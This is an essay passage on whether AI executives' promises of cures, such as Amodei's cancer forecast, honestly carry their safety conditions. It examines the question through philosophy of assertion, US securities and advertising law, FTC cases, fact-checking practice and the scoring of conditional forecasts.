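If challenged about the sentence, the executive can say, "I did say *as long as*." Mobsters rely on the same kind of defence when they tell a shopkeeper it would be a shame if such a nice shop burned down. Elisabeth Camp, in *Just saying, just kidding*, argues that such indirectness gives speakers significant but incomplete protection. People can hold a speaker to the unstated message if every reasonable interpretation of the words involves a commitment to it.

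A speaker can deny a suggestion only if their words have another reasonable reading. If even the remotest alternative were enough, according to a 2017 essay on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), insinuation would be a "get out of jail free" card, and speakers would bear no responsibility for how anyone understood them. By Camp's test, the executive is accountable for suggesting that safety is under control, because it is hard to find another reason for mentioning today's level of care. A speaker who says "if we solve safety, which we haven't yet" isn't accountable for listeners who ignore the clause, because the natural reading is the conditional one.

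A speaker can leave room for denial without planning to. The philosopher Sam Berstler told MIT News that deniability can be "just a byproduct" of other established habits, including the ones people use to save face. An executive at an investor event, for example, may leave AI's dangers vague because discussing them there would seem tactless.

### What Amodei's 10 to 25% allows him to say

Honesty also requires a speaker's promises to be consistent with the risks the speaker has acknowledged elsewhere. Amodei has given figures that allow this to be checked, although reporters differ on which events the figures refer to.

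In October 2023 the technology newsletter Newcomer quoted Dario Amodei as putting the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" between 10% and 25%. The remark probably comes from The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), a podcast interview from that month that includes a segment on the probability of an AI catastrophe. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), an interviewer later asked for his "p(doom)", which Axios explains as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, and put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance on their going "really, really well".

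Neither answer mentions extinction. A permanent dictatorship, or an engineered plague that killed a billion people, would also be a catastrophe on the scale of civilization. So when Nolan wrote that Amodei gives a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, he described a narrower and worse event than Amodei had.

The figures may not reflect exactly what Amodei thinks now. He warned in his January 2026 essay that nothing in it was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) still cited the 25% figure in September, two months before the roadshow video.

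If a catastrophe would rule out the cures, the chance of the cures can't be higher than the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. A 10% risk of catastrophe therefore limits confidence in the cures to 90%, and a 25% risk limits it to 75%.

Some catastrophes might still allow a cure. If the chance of a cure after a catastrophe were one in five, the 75% limit would rise to 80%. The limit also depends on timing, because Amodei predicted the cures in less than a decade but put no date on the catastrophe. If half of the 25% risk lay beyond that decade, the limit would be 87.5%. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, a figure that is easier to compare with the forecast. Anyone who agrees with Hubinger can't be 90% confident that people will be living without cancer in ten years.

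These limits don't account for any of the ordinary obstacles to a cure, such as the trials. To predict the cures under Benton and Turri's rule, Amodei needs an overall chance above 50%. If a catastrophe would rule out the cures and the risk of one is 25%, he must be more than 67% sure that the cures will come if there is no catastrophe. If the risk is 10%, he must be more than 56% sure.

| Wording | Whether a 10% to 25% risk of catastrophe allows it |
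|---|---|
| "AI will certainly cure cancer" | No |
| "AI will cure cancer" | Not under the knowledge rule; it can be allowed if assertion needs only weak belief |
| "I predict that AI will cure cancer" | Yes, if the speaker is more than 56% to 67% sure of a cure without a catastrophe |
| "AI could cure cancer" | Yes, even at low confidence |
| "If we avoid a catastrophe, AI will cure cancer" | Yes, because the risk doesn't affect this claim, though the medical part still needs support |

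So the figures don't show that Amodei contradicted himself. His 2025 answer gave a 25% chance of disaster and a 75% chance of things going "really, really well", which leaves no room for a middling future. If going "really, really well" includes the cures, he was about 75% confident of them, which is enough for a proper prediction but not for a flat "will" under the knowledge rule. Nobody could tell from the flat "will" that the speaker sees a one in four chance of disaster.

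### Four possible duties

A speaker who wanted to treat a silent audience as fairly as Aubrey treated Pullings might accept four duties:

1. State the condition in the same breath as the benefit.
2. Say how likely the condition is to hold.
3. Correct misreadings that you know about.
4. Use the same wording for every audience.

Brevity is a weak excuse for leaving out a single condition, because "If AI is built safely, it will cure cancer" is just five words longer than "AI will cure cancer". Amodei has included a condition in live speech, though a vague one. At Davos in January 2025, according to an article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he said AI could double human lifespans in as little as five to ten years "if we really get this AI stuff right".

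Mentioning a danger near a prediction isn't quite the same as making the prediction conditional on avoiding that danger. In a podcast transcript from the World Economic Forum, Amodei says of AI, "It will help us cure cancer", and soon afterwards, "But there are these immense and grave risks." With "but", the risks are a second thing to expect alongside the cure. Without an "if", listeners aren't told that the risks could prevent the cure.

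A better objection to stating every condition is that it takes too long, since no one can list laboratory capacity, trials, regulators and insurers each time they mention cancer. A speaker could reasonably state only the conditions that have a serious chance of failing, that the audience may not think of, and that would affect what the audience does. Someone who sees a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe would then include safety. Andreessen, who thinks AI has practically no chance of killing everyone, could leave it out and mention clinical trials instead.

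A general duty to give a probability is harder to defend, because many speakers have no figure they could justify, and a bare number can mislead, as the history of Amodei's 10% to 25% shows. A narrower duty seems right for someone who has published a figure and is now asking people to invest on the strength of the promise. That person should repeat the figure and say what event it refers to. Someone without a figure can honestly say that the risk is serious and that they don't know how large it is.

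The duty to correct misreadings also needs limits. In the Davos remarks, Amodei introduced one estimate with "If I had to guess", but Windows Central dropped the hedge in its headline, *Anthropic CEO says AI will extend human lifespan by 150 years*. An executive can't correct every such headline, so the duty is more reasonable when a misreading has spread widely, benefits the speaker and could be fixed in one sentence. NIK's caption on the roadshow clip meets all three tests. Legal advice to stay quiet during a share sale may be a good reason to delay a correction, but only until the restrictions end.

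One speaker can add five words that state a condition far more easily than a million viewers can each find and read a long essay. Speakers could object that adults have duties too, since everyone knows that predictions can fail and anyone who wants Amodei's conditions can read his essays. That is a fair expectation of analysts who are paid to read a 300-page prospectus, but much less fair of a cancer patient who sees a clip on a phone.

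Speakers can word a prediction differently for different audiences, but every audience should come away with the same understanding of what the speaker promised and on what terms. Doctors describe the same prognosis differently to colleagues and to patients, and researchers at a workshop on safe AI can leave the safety condition unstated because they all share it. But someone who had read only Anthropic's prospectus ("if managed well", "could") and someone who had seen only the clip ("will", "less than a decade") would understand the promise differently.

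### Whether openness can mislead

A more radical objection is that telling listeners more may leave them understanding less. Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, argues from the case of climate science that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Part of the worry is that the public has a mistaken picture of how science works. When scientists are open about their work, people who imagine that good scientists never disagree or use their judgment may conclude that something is wrong with normal research.

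Something similar could happen with the safety condition. A listener might hear "if AI is built safely" and conclude that the medicines would be unsafe, or hear "25%" and take it as the chance that a drug would fail. This worry is plausible because readers in the experiment by Bott and colleagues rated scientists as less confident after a meaningless caveat.

*Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news raises trust, while openness about bad news lowers it. It concludes that the surest way to keep the public's trust would be to have only good news to report, which might require lying. The paper calls this a problem and recommends teaching people that science is fallible. By the same reasoning, an AI company that honestly states the condition attached to a predicted benefit may lose trust to a competitor that leaves it out.

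Moore (2018) answers John with a precedent from medicine. In a 1961 survey, 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer said they would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients might kill themselves. Moore uses the survey to remind readers that experts often distrust the public, as well as being distrusted by it. Doctors have since largely stopped withholding diagnoses, and few patients would want them to start again.

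Other philosophers reject John's conclusion too. In *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, Kelsall treats it as a form of paternalism that would permit experts to lie to sustain trust. In *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, Figdor (2023) argues that John's case looks weak once we consider the role of journalists. Much of what the public hears about science comes through journalists, who can't pass on a condition that the speaker withheld.

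Even if John's argument is right about climate scientists, it doesn't extend easily to executives. It is most persuasive when experts have a well-supported finding that the public would wrongly doubt. No comparable evidence supports the prediction of a cure for cancer within ten years. The duty to state the condition is also much narrower than a duty of full transparency, since a company can say what a promise depends on without publishing its internal emails. If listeners are likely to misunderstand the condition, the speaker can word it more clearly, for example by saying "AI could help us cure cancer, but only if we keep control of it."

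John does propose one standard, that scientists should not engage in "wishful speaking". Roughly, this means telling people something because it would be useful for them to believe it. An executive selling shares is under more pressure to do this than most scientists. Amodei published reasons for his medical optimism two years before the roadshow, so the forecast wasn't simply invented for investors. But those reasons were for a forecast that began "if everything goes right", and they don't support giving investors the forecast without that condition.

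## What the law asks of promises that carry qualifications

Regulators have had to decide how close a condition must be to the promise it qualifies, because people buy shares and products based on what companies tell them. US securities law often lets a company put the condition in a separate document, as long as investors get it before they buy. Advertising regulators want the condition much closer to the claim.

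### Forecasts made to investors

Lawyers call a company's statement about its own future a *forward-looking statement*. Expected revenue and plans for new products are typical examples. Investors often sue when such forecasts fail, so in 1995 Congress created a safe harbour, a set of circumstances in which a failed forecast can't make the company liable in a private lawsuit. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, any one of these is enough:

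- The company identifies the statement as a forecast and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the results materially different.
- The statement is immaterial, which roughly means too unimportant to affect an investor's decision.
- The investor can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

"If we do this right" would hardly count as a meaningful caution, because it doesn't identify any factor. "If AI is built safely" identifies one, but leaves out clinical trials, approval and access. A company relying on the first route would therefore need to list more conditions than most critics ask for when they object to a missing "if".

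Congress made the requirement easier to meet for spoken forecasts. The speaker has to say that the statement is a forecast and that actual results could differ materially, and then name a readily available document that explains why. A speaker can therefore make a bold claim on stage and a careful one in a filing, provided they direct listeners to the filing at the time. An executive who mentions the condition only when a journalist objects hasn't met this requirement.

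This law doesn't require someone who later loses confidence in a forecast to say so, because Congress specified that the safe harbour creates no duty to update.

### Why the safe harbour doesn't cover a first share sale

The safe harbour excludes forecasts "made in connection with an initial public offering", a company's first sale of shares to the public, unless the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) makes an exception, which it doesn't appear to have done. Congress also limited the protection to companies that already have to file regular reports with the SEC, and a company going public usually doesn't have to yet. So Anthropic could not rely on the safe harbour for the roadshow video.

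The law professor Amanda Rose has argued in a letter to the SEC that the exclusion harms reasonable investors by silencing nearly all public projections by management during these sales. Amodei's forecast about four diseases is an odd exception. It isn't a projection of Anthropic's revenue and may not meet the legal definition of a forward-looking statement, although a lawyer could argue that it is one of the assumptions behind the company's plans.

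Without the safe harbour, the ordinary rules on selling shares apply. Under the SEC's (2005) overhaul of its share-offering rules, a roadshow presented live to a live audience counts as a spoken offer, while a recorded one counts as a written offer, known as a *free writing prospectus*. A company going public must either file its recorded roadshow with the SEC or make at least one version available to any potential investor without restriction. The SEC wanted ordinary investors to see the kind of presentation that companies had often reserved for institutions. Unrestricted access also makes it easy for anyone to cut out one sentence and post it on X.

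Section 12(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933 covers roadshows that offer shares, whether spoken or written. A buyer can sue if the roadshow contained an untrue statement of a material fact or omitted a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. A buyer who wins can return the shares and get the money back, but a seller who took reasonable care has a defence. Only people who bought in the original offering can use this section against the company, so it wouldn't help someone who saw the clip and bought shares on the stock exchange a week later.

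The formal registration statement, which includes the prospectus, is also subject to Section 11, under which the SEC expects a more diligent investigation of the facts. A free writing prospectus normally isn't, as the law firm Cooley explains in its *Comment Letter on Modernizing Registered Offering Rules* (2026). Anthropic's most careful wording about cures therefore appeared where liability is strictest, while Amodei's boldest forecast appeared in a video under the lighter rule. Lawyers may have checked the filing more closely than the video's script, which would explain the difference, but nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

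When the SEC decides whether a seller misled a buyer under Section 12(a)(2), it considers only what the buyer had been told by the time of the contract to buy. Anthropic's prospectus came out two weeks before the video, so the condition in it could count. If an executive later said in an interview that the forecast had always depended on safety, that would be too late for anyone who had already bought.

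### Caution, opinion and praise

A company outside the safe harbour can rely on an older, judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution", under which a forecast surrounded by specific enough warnings doesn't mislead a reasonable investor. The law firm Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) says that public and private companies can both use the doctrine, that the exact standard varies between federal circuits, and that the company must not have intended to deceive. In the 1995 law, by contrast, the routes to protection are alternatives, so on a literal reading good warnings would protect even a speaker who knew the forecast was wrong.

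If a disappointed investor sued over the cancer forecast, Anthropic could point to the long section on risks in its prospectus, including its admission that its safeguards are incomplete. Those warnings would help if the forecast failed because the safety condition wasn't met. But a warning has to cover the reason the promise failed, so they would help much less if the drugs were still in trials, unless the company had also warned about that.

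The words "I think" offer some protection too. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about a registration statement, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But it can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would need. Someone who writes "we believe this is legal" without having asked a lawyer may be liable even if the belief is sincere. By that reasoning, "I think" would protect Amodei if people still get cancer after the decade passes, but not if he had no real grounds for the forecast. Amodei could cite the 2024 essay as his grounds, and an investor could reply that the sentence left out the essay's conditions.

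Courts also excuse *puffery*, praise so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it. "An age of miracles" probably qualifies. The forecast about diseases is harder to excuse this way because it names four groups of diseases and gives a deadline. A defence lawyer might still argue that investors don't buy shares in a software company because of a remark about the end of heart disease, and Amodei's admission in August that most people find the cancer line deceptive would support that argument. The argument would be awkward for Anthropic because the company would be saying that its chief executive's best-known promise is too implausible to mislead anyone.

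### The comparison with Elizabeth Holmes

In November, several critics compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos. Marcus reproduced four such posts. In the best of them, Charlotte Alter asked how a claim by Amodei that AI can cure cancer is meaningfully different from Holmes's claim that Theranos "can" test blood, when both use "can" to mean that something may one day be possible.

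How the law treats a claim that a product "can" do something depends on what listeners took "can" to mean. Theranos was already selling blood tests to patients in pharmacies, so people took its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, to be describing what its machine did at the time. In 2018 the SEC accused Theranos and Holmes of falsely telling investors that a portable analyser could run a comprehensive range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. According to the SEC, the analyser could complete only a small number of tests, and the company ran most patients' tests on other manufacturers' machines. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, and the judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

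The comparison with Theranos fails on the central point. Theranos's own laboratory records could have proved its claim about the analyser false on the day it was made. No record can yet disprove the prediction that "cancer will be a relic of the past in less than a decade", because the decade hasn't passed. Amodei also didn't say that Claude cures cancer now, and investors knew that it doesn't.

The comparison holds in other respects. Both executives were raising money, and both asked investors to rely on technical knowledge that most investors lack. A forecast also implies that the speaker believes it and has grounds for it. If an executive privately thought a cure was unlikely, or had seen internal results that pointed the other way, the forecast would misrepresent facts that already existed, as Holmes's claims did. There is no evidence of that in Amodei's case, and his published arguments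 suggest that he believes what he said.

The comparison would better fit Anthropic's claims about its existing products, if any proved false. For example, the founders told investors that the company's work can cut the time needed to write a clinical trial report "from months to minutes". A drug company could check that claim this year because it is about present ability.

Alter's question still points to a real danger in the word "can". "Our system can find new drugs" may mean that it has found some or that it might, and an investor may think it has when the speaker only means that it might. The speaker can avoid this by saying "may one day be able to". Adding "if built safely" wouldn't help, because the doubt is about whether the ability exists yet.

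### What advertisers must put beside the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates advertising in the United States, treats an ad as deceptive if it contains a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that matters to their decision to buy or use the product. If a claim would mislead without further information, the advertiser must disclose that information "clearly and conspicuously". *.com Disclosures* (2013), a guide by FTC staff, explains how this standard applies to online advertising. The guide isn't law, and following it doesn't guarantee that an ad is legal, but it is unusually specific about where to put a condition.

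The best place for a disclosure is inside the claim. Where that isn't practical, staff advise advertisers to put the disclosure as close to the claim as possible, make it prominent and use language the audience understands. A spoken claim needs a spoken disclosure. If people can reach the ad by different routes, the advertiser may have to repeat the disclosure. A disclosure that "some consumers might find" isn't enough, because the overall impression people take away is what counts. If a platform leaves no room for a disclosure the ad needs, the advertiser shouldn't run the ad there.

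Suppose an AI company advertises a chatbot subscription in a two-minute video. A narrator says "AI will cure cancer" in the first ten seconds, and the words "if built safely" appear in small type at the end. The ad breaks nearly all of this advice. The condition is far from the claim, it is written while the claim is spoken, and many viewers will have stopped watching before it appears. Anyone who sees only a clip of the opening will miss it. The company also can't claim it lacked space for such a short condition.

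Whether the FTC would object also depends on the audience. A person who wants help with emails probably wouldn't choose a chatbot because of what AI may do for cancer. But when an advertiser targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react, and its examples of such groups include the terminally ill. A cancer patient might well pay for a product from the company that seems closest to a cure.

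Stating the condition in the claim would fix only part of the problem. Before an ad runs, advertisers need evidence for every objective claim that reasonable consumers take from it. If the ad has more than one reasonable interpretation, they need evidence for each. So even if half the viewers supplied the safety condition for themselves, the company would still need evidence for the unconditional promise that the other half heard. It would also need evidence for the conditional promise, and nobody has yet tested whether a safe AI cures cancer. "We are building AI that we hope will help cure cancer" would be much easier to support.

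The CAP Code governs non-broadcast advertising in the UK. Its *Misleading advertising* rules prohibit marketers from misleading people by omitting significant limitations. A qualification may clarify a claim, but it must not mislead by contradicting it. FTC staff similarly warn that a disclosure "cannot cure a false claim". The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which enforces the British code, gives the example of a "free" offer in its *New CAP Guidance on qualifying claims*. If an ad offers a free phone but the small print adds a packing fee, the phone isn't free, however clear the small print is.

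"If built safely" normally clarifies the claim "AI will cure cancer", because a reader can combine the two into one sensible conditional claim, but it contradicts "AI will cure cancer whatever happens". The case is harder when the speaker thinks the condition will probably fail. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the condition rules out about a quarter of the futures in which the promise might come true, a significant limitation that an advertiser shouldn't omit. With a 90% chance, it rules out nearly all of them, and the small print contradicts the headline, much as it does in the free phone example.

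Several other British rules would cause trouble for the promise even with the condition attached:

- Marketers must hold documentary evidence for claims that consumers will regard as objective and that evidence could establish.
- They must not mislead people by implying that everyone accepts a claim when informed or scientific opinion is significantly divided, as it is on a ten-year deadline for cancer.
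- They may use obvious exaggeration that people are unlikely to take literally, but only if it doesn't materially mislead.

The ASA judges an ad by its likely effect on consumers, not the marketer's intent. LaCroix and colleagues propose a similar standard for technical language. The British code is in one respect less strict than the FTC's guidance, because the ASA considers limits on time or space and any steps the marketer took to give the information elsewhere. A company could try to defend a short post by pointing to a linked page. FTC staff sometimes accept a link too, but not for a condition that is an integral part of the claim.

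### Two cases about exaggerated AI

The FTC has recently acted against several companies over what they said their AI could do. One was Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the news site AlgeriaTech, Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but independent testing found about 53%, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit lists the terms of the final order in *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims without "competent and reliable evidence", keep that evidence, notify affected customers and report to the FTC for four years. The list doesn't include a fine.

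In August 2025 the FTC accused Air AI of misleading entrepreneurs and small businesses about how much their businesses would grow, how much they could earn and whether they could get refunds. CFO Dive reports that the settlement, announced in March 2026, bans the company and its owners from marketing or selling business opportunities. It includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended most of it because the defendants couldn't pay. They will pay $50,000. Because Air AI settled, the FTC's claims remain allegations.

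Both cases concern products that customers had already bought. An investigator could run Workado's detector on a set of essays, or compare an entrepreneur's earnings with what the sales pitch promised. An investigator can't test an AI company's forecast for medicine in the 2030s in a comparable way, and neither case shows that the FTC would act against such a forecast.

The FTC has also become more selective. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against the AI company Rytr, partly because it considered the order unduly burdensome, according to the law firm Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. But it still pursues false claims about AI products. A month later it resolved a case against Growth Cave, and DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) treats the case as a sign of the agency's continued focus on how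 companies market AI.

### Speech that sells nothing

Most promises about AI and cancer have appeared outside advertisements and share offerings. The FTC Act covers advertising, marketing and sales, so it has little bearing on an essay like *Machines of Loving Grace*, which offers readers nothing to buy. The US Constitution also protects opinions about science and politics much more strongly than it protects advertising. An executive can publish an unconditional promise of a cure in an essay without the evidence an advertiser would need.

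Cooley notes that a company's statements outside a securities offering are still subject to Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud in connection with buying or selling securities. But an investor suing under that rule has to show that the speaker meant to deceive or was reckless, which is hard to do when the speaker seems to believe the forecast.

An SEC rule lets a company planning its first share sale speak more freely until 30 days before it files for the sale, provided it doesn't mention the offering and takes reasonable steps to stop the statement from spreading during those 30 days. On 23 September, 33 days before Anthropic's filing, Amodei forecast that AI could help to cure most diseases within five to ten years. Four days later would have been too late for that rule, but listeners would have needed to hear the forecast's condition just as much.

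Old statements can also become part of an offering. The SEC doesn't count historical material on a company's website as a current offer if the company labels it as historical and keeps it in a separate section. The company loses that protection if it refers to the material when selling its shares. A company can also become responsible for someone else's words if it adopts them or was closely enough involved in producing them. NIK wrote the caption on the roadshow clip, but if Anthropic had reposted it to promote the shares, an investor could have argued that the caption had become Anthropic's statement.

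Companies may soon have more freedom to talk during a first share sale. Debevoise's *SEC Call to Modernize the IPO Process* (2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called the current restrictions a "spider web" and that the agency is preparing recommendations to modernize the process. Cooley wants companies going public to be able to release forecasts in the ordinary course of business, including clinical timelines, and to speak at conferences if they don't discuss the offering. It argues that anti-fraud rules would still protect investors. Those rules cover false and misleading statements, but they wouldn't make a company state the safety condition every time it mentioned a cure.

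These rules apply even less to lobbying. When Altman told senators that AI might one day help to cure cancer, he was neither advertising a product nor offering shares. A witness who knowingly lies to Congress can face prosecution, but a sincere forecast isn't a lie, and the duty to tell the truth doesn't require a witness to state a condition close to the promise it qualifies. The senators were deciding how to regulate AI, so they needed the condition at least as much as someone choosing a chatbot does.

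## How reporters and fact-checkers can keep the condition in the claim

The law does not restrict most public promises about AI, so whether people hear the safety condition often depends on the journalists who report them. A reporter can restore a missing condition in half a sentence. Fact-checkers have a harder task because they usually give a verdict, and nobody can say today whether cancer will be a relic of the past in 2036.

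### Why fact-checkers avoid predictions

Fact-checking organisations mostly decline to rate predictions. FactCheckNI, in Northern Ireland, checks only public statements "based on past or present actions", according to its *Process*. In an earlier version of the policy, it wrote, "We can't check the future". It would check a claim that cross-border trade doubled in the last two years, but not a prediction that it will double in the next two. In its guide for readers, *How do I know when a claim can be fact-checked?*, Ireland's The Journal FactCheck also rules out anything that hasn't happened yet, such as an event that someone expects by 2100.

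Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, describes PolitiFact, an American website that rates the accuracy of what politicians say. WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, explained in a report on the site that fact-checking is about facts, "not opinions and predictions". PolitiFact's editors also allow for hyperbole in political speech. They could excuse "relics of the past" as hyperbole, but the deadline of less than a decade makes the line more than exaggeration for effect.

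Fact-checkers can assess a claim without rating it "true" or "false". FactCheckNI can call a claim "unsubstantiated" when there is too little information. Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking*, an archived guide to three American organisations, describes two other approaches. The Washington Post's Fact Checker used a picture of scales for claims that were too hard to verify or needed more time, and FactCheck.org explained what was right and wrong in a claim instead of rating it. An explanation suits a forecast best because it can include the condition. A label such as "unsubstantiated" could make readers think the forecast has already failed a test.

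Political scientists have argued over whether fact-checkers keep to their own limits. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, objected that fact-checkers rate predictions and treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact. They argued that both habits assume that facts are unambiguous and leave no room for genuine political debate about them. Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that they had overgeneralised, partly from outlets that don't check facts regularly, and presented a study that found fact-checking highly consistent. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that fact-checkers with the same political bias would also agree with each other, and that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and unverifiable claims about the future.

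Uscinski is right about predictions. If ten fact-checkers today all rated the end of cancer by 2036 "false", they would be consistent but still guessing. The complaint about compound statements also matters, because Amodei's forecast covers four groups of diseases, and a single verdict could hide a success with one of them. But neither complaint is a reason to ignore the claims surrounding a forecast, many of which are about the past or present.

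### What a reporter can check now

The easiest first step is to check the speaker's exact words. PolitiFact's editors look for "mitigating words or phrases" and read the comments before and after the claim, according to Ballotpedia. Written accounts of the roadshow don't make clear whether "if we do this right" came before or after the sentence about the four diseases, but a reporter can find out by watching the 42-minute video.

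The next step is to compare the claim with what the speaker has told other audiences. In the August post where Amodei called the cancer line a cliché, he also doubted that a "glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" would win back the public's trust, The New World reported. Twelve weeks later he was marketing shares with a stronger version of the cancer line. A reporter can print both quotations with their dates and ask him what changed.

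Reporters can already check some earlier forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 12 prominent predictions, five of which it had graded by mid-August. One was right, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The predictions the site counts as misses include Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five verdicts are far too few to calculate a success rate, and the site picks "the loudest" predictions, which may also be the rashest. Still, a reporter can fairly mention that a speaker has missed a date before.

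Each condition behind a promise also gives a checker something to look up. Full Fact's *How we fact check* explains that the British organisation checks the assumption underlying a claim as well as the evidence. The promise of a cure assumes capability, control, approval and access. On capability, The Argument points out that Amodei's idea of curing cancer relies on AI repeatedly training better AI, so a checker would want to know how much AI research AI already does, as well as how good it is at biology. On control, the checker can quote Anthropic's admission that people have circumvented its safeguards. For approval and access, recent trial lengths and the share of patients who get existing treatments are on public record in many countries.

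Fact-checkers tend to scrutinize alleged dangers more than alleged benefits. Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, told the AI Now Institute that governments are making policies and large investments "just based on potentials and promises". Birhane wants them to demand sound empirical evidence for the benefits too. That demand is fair for a product on sale today. Supporters of a forecast for the 2030s can't provide all that evidence, but they can at least show how far each condition has been met.

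A reporter can also check whether the speaker acts as if the condition might not be met. Anthropic's six-week training delay and its transfer of more than 100 people to projects such as alignment suggest that its managers don't regard safety as settled. But a reporter should not judge the speaker's sincerity. FactCheckNI assesses whether claims are accurate and doesn't question speakers' motives. A reporter following that approach would report what Anthropic did, what it gave up and whether it might have done the same anyway, and let readers draw their own conclusions.

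### What journalists have done with AI benefit claims

Fact-checking organisations seem to have published few, if any, rated verdicts on the benefits of AI. In July 2026, PolitiFact examined Donald Trump's statement that the AI industry needs "more energy than the entire country produces right now". That statement is about a present need, so the site's rule against checking predictions didn't apply.

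News reporters have come closer. The Decoder, a site that covers AI, looked into a story that Greg Brockman and others shared about a dog with cancer. On ChatGPT's recommendation, the owner paid a laboratory $3,000 to sequence the dog's healthy and tumour genomes. He then used AI systems to find a target for a vaccine, and Grok, a rival company's model, for the final design. He said the cancer had shrunk by about 75%. The dog was not cured, and The Decoder objected that nobody had proved the vaccine worked. Because all of this had already happened, the reporters could check it without discussing the future, and the safety condition never came up.

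In HM Treasury's *Business* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the British minister Lord Livermore said that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year, provided that people "embrace it fully and safely". He attributed the estimate to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). He put the condition in the same sentence as the benefit, which few executives do, but he didn't explain what would count as "fully" or "safely", so the condition is hard to check.

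The IMF's *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* is more useful to a fact-checker. It states that the full gains depend on infrastructure, finance for innovation, regulation, skills and open trade, and it identifies bottlenecks in each area. A reporter can check in a year whether any of those bottlenecks has eased.

Livermore's number needs checking as well. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports that Britain's budget watchdog expects AI to add at most 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth within ten years, mostly in the second half of the decade. The watchdog considers the effect highly uncertain. Its figure is about half the IMF's, perhaps because the two bodies assumed different rates of adoption. Both numbers are also the top of a range, which listeners easily mistake for the likely result. Governments use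 such figures in budgeting, and Parker's *Measuring up* notes that official estimates of AI's potential savings informed the 2025 Spending Review.

### Scoring a forecast that contains an "if"

People who bet on a conditional forecast get their money back if the condition fails. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the trouble of arranging these refunds as one reason prediction markets have been slow to offer such bets.

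Scorers who work with probabilities use the same rule. They score a conditional forecast only if the condition holds, and otherwise they void it. They often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and answering 50% to everything gets 0.25.

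The speaker in the invented example from the first section was 70% sure that people would build AI safely and 90% sure of a cure if they did:

| What happens | Score for the 70% | Score for the 90% |
|---|---|---|
| AI is safe and the cure comes | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| AI is safe and no cure comes | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| AI is not safe | 0.49 | Void |

The word "void" creates a loophole. If no cure has come by the deadline, the speaker can avoid the 0.81 by saying that people hadn't really built AI safely. A loose definition of "safely" makes this easy, since somebody can always find a chatbot that gave dangerous advice.

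Defining the condition in advance closes the loophole, provided that someone other than the speaker can judge whether it was met without knowing whether the cure came. The speaker should also give a probability for the condition itself. This forecast is unconditional, so it never becomes void, although nobody would be left to score it after the worst catastrophe. In the example, a speaker who blames a missing cure on unsafe AI receives a penalty of 0.49, which is worse than the penalty for answering 50% to everything. The speaker could avoid that penalty by giving safety a probability of only 10% from the start, but then listeners would know how doubtful the promise was.

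AI might also be safe only because it is weak. If progress stopped next year, people could keep perfect control of AI and still get no cure, and the conditional forecast would count as wrong. A speaker who thinks that unfair should add to the condition that AI becomes capable enough, and give a probability for that too.

Even an accurate conditional forecast doesn't show that safety work brings a cure closer. Alexander uses an election to explain why. The economy may be more likely to do badly if the Democrats win, but only because a bad economy helps them win. Similarly, a world that manages to control AI may also be better at running hospitals and drug trials, and some of its cures might come from that.

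To separate the two, a forecaster has to compare futures that differ only in how safe AI is. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing whether AI forecasters can make this kind of comparison in *Freeciv*, a strategy game where researchers can reload a saved game and change one thing. About a year earlier, it found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, so a reporter shouldn't yet ask a chatbot to supply the probabilities an executive left out.

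### Track records, including those of sceptics

A long record is more informative than a single score, since even a 90% forecast should fail one time in ten. Greenberg and Travis M. compiled such a record in *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, written for Clearer Thinking, a website about better reasoning. They searched X for words such as "predict" and "will", looked through news stories and interviews, and asked an AI research tool for more. They kept predictions whose stated or clearly implied deadline had passed, and left out trivial ones and those Musk could easily make true himself.

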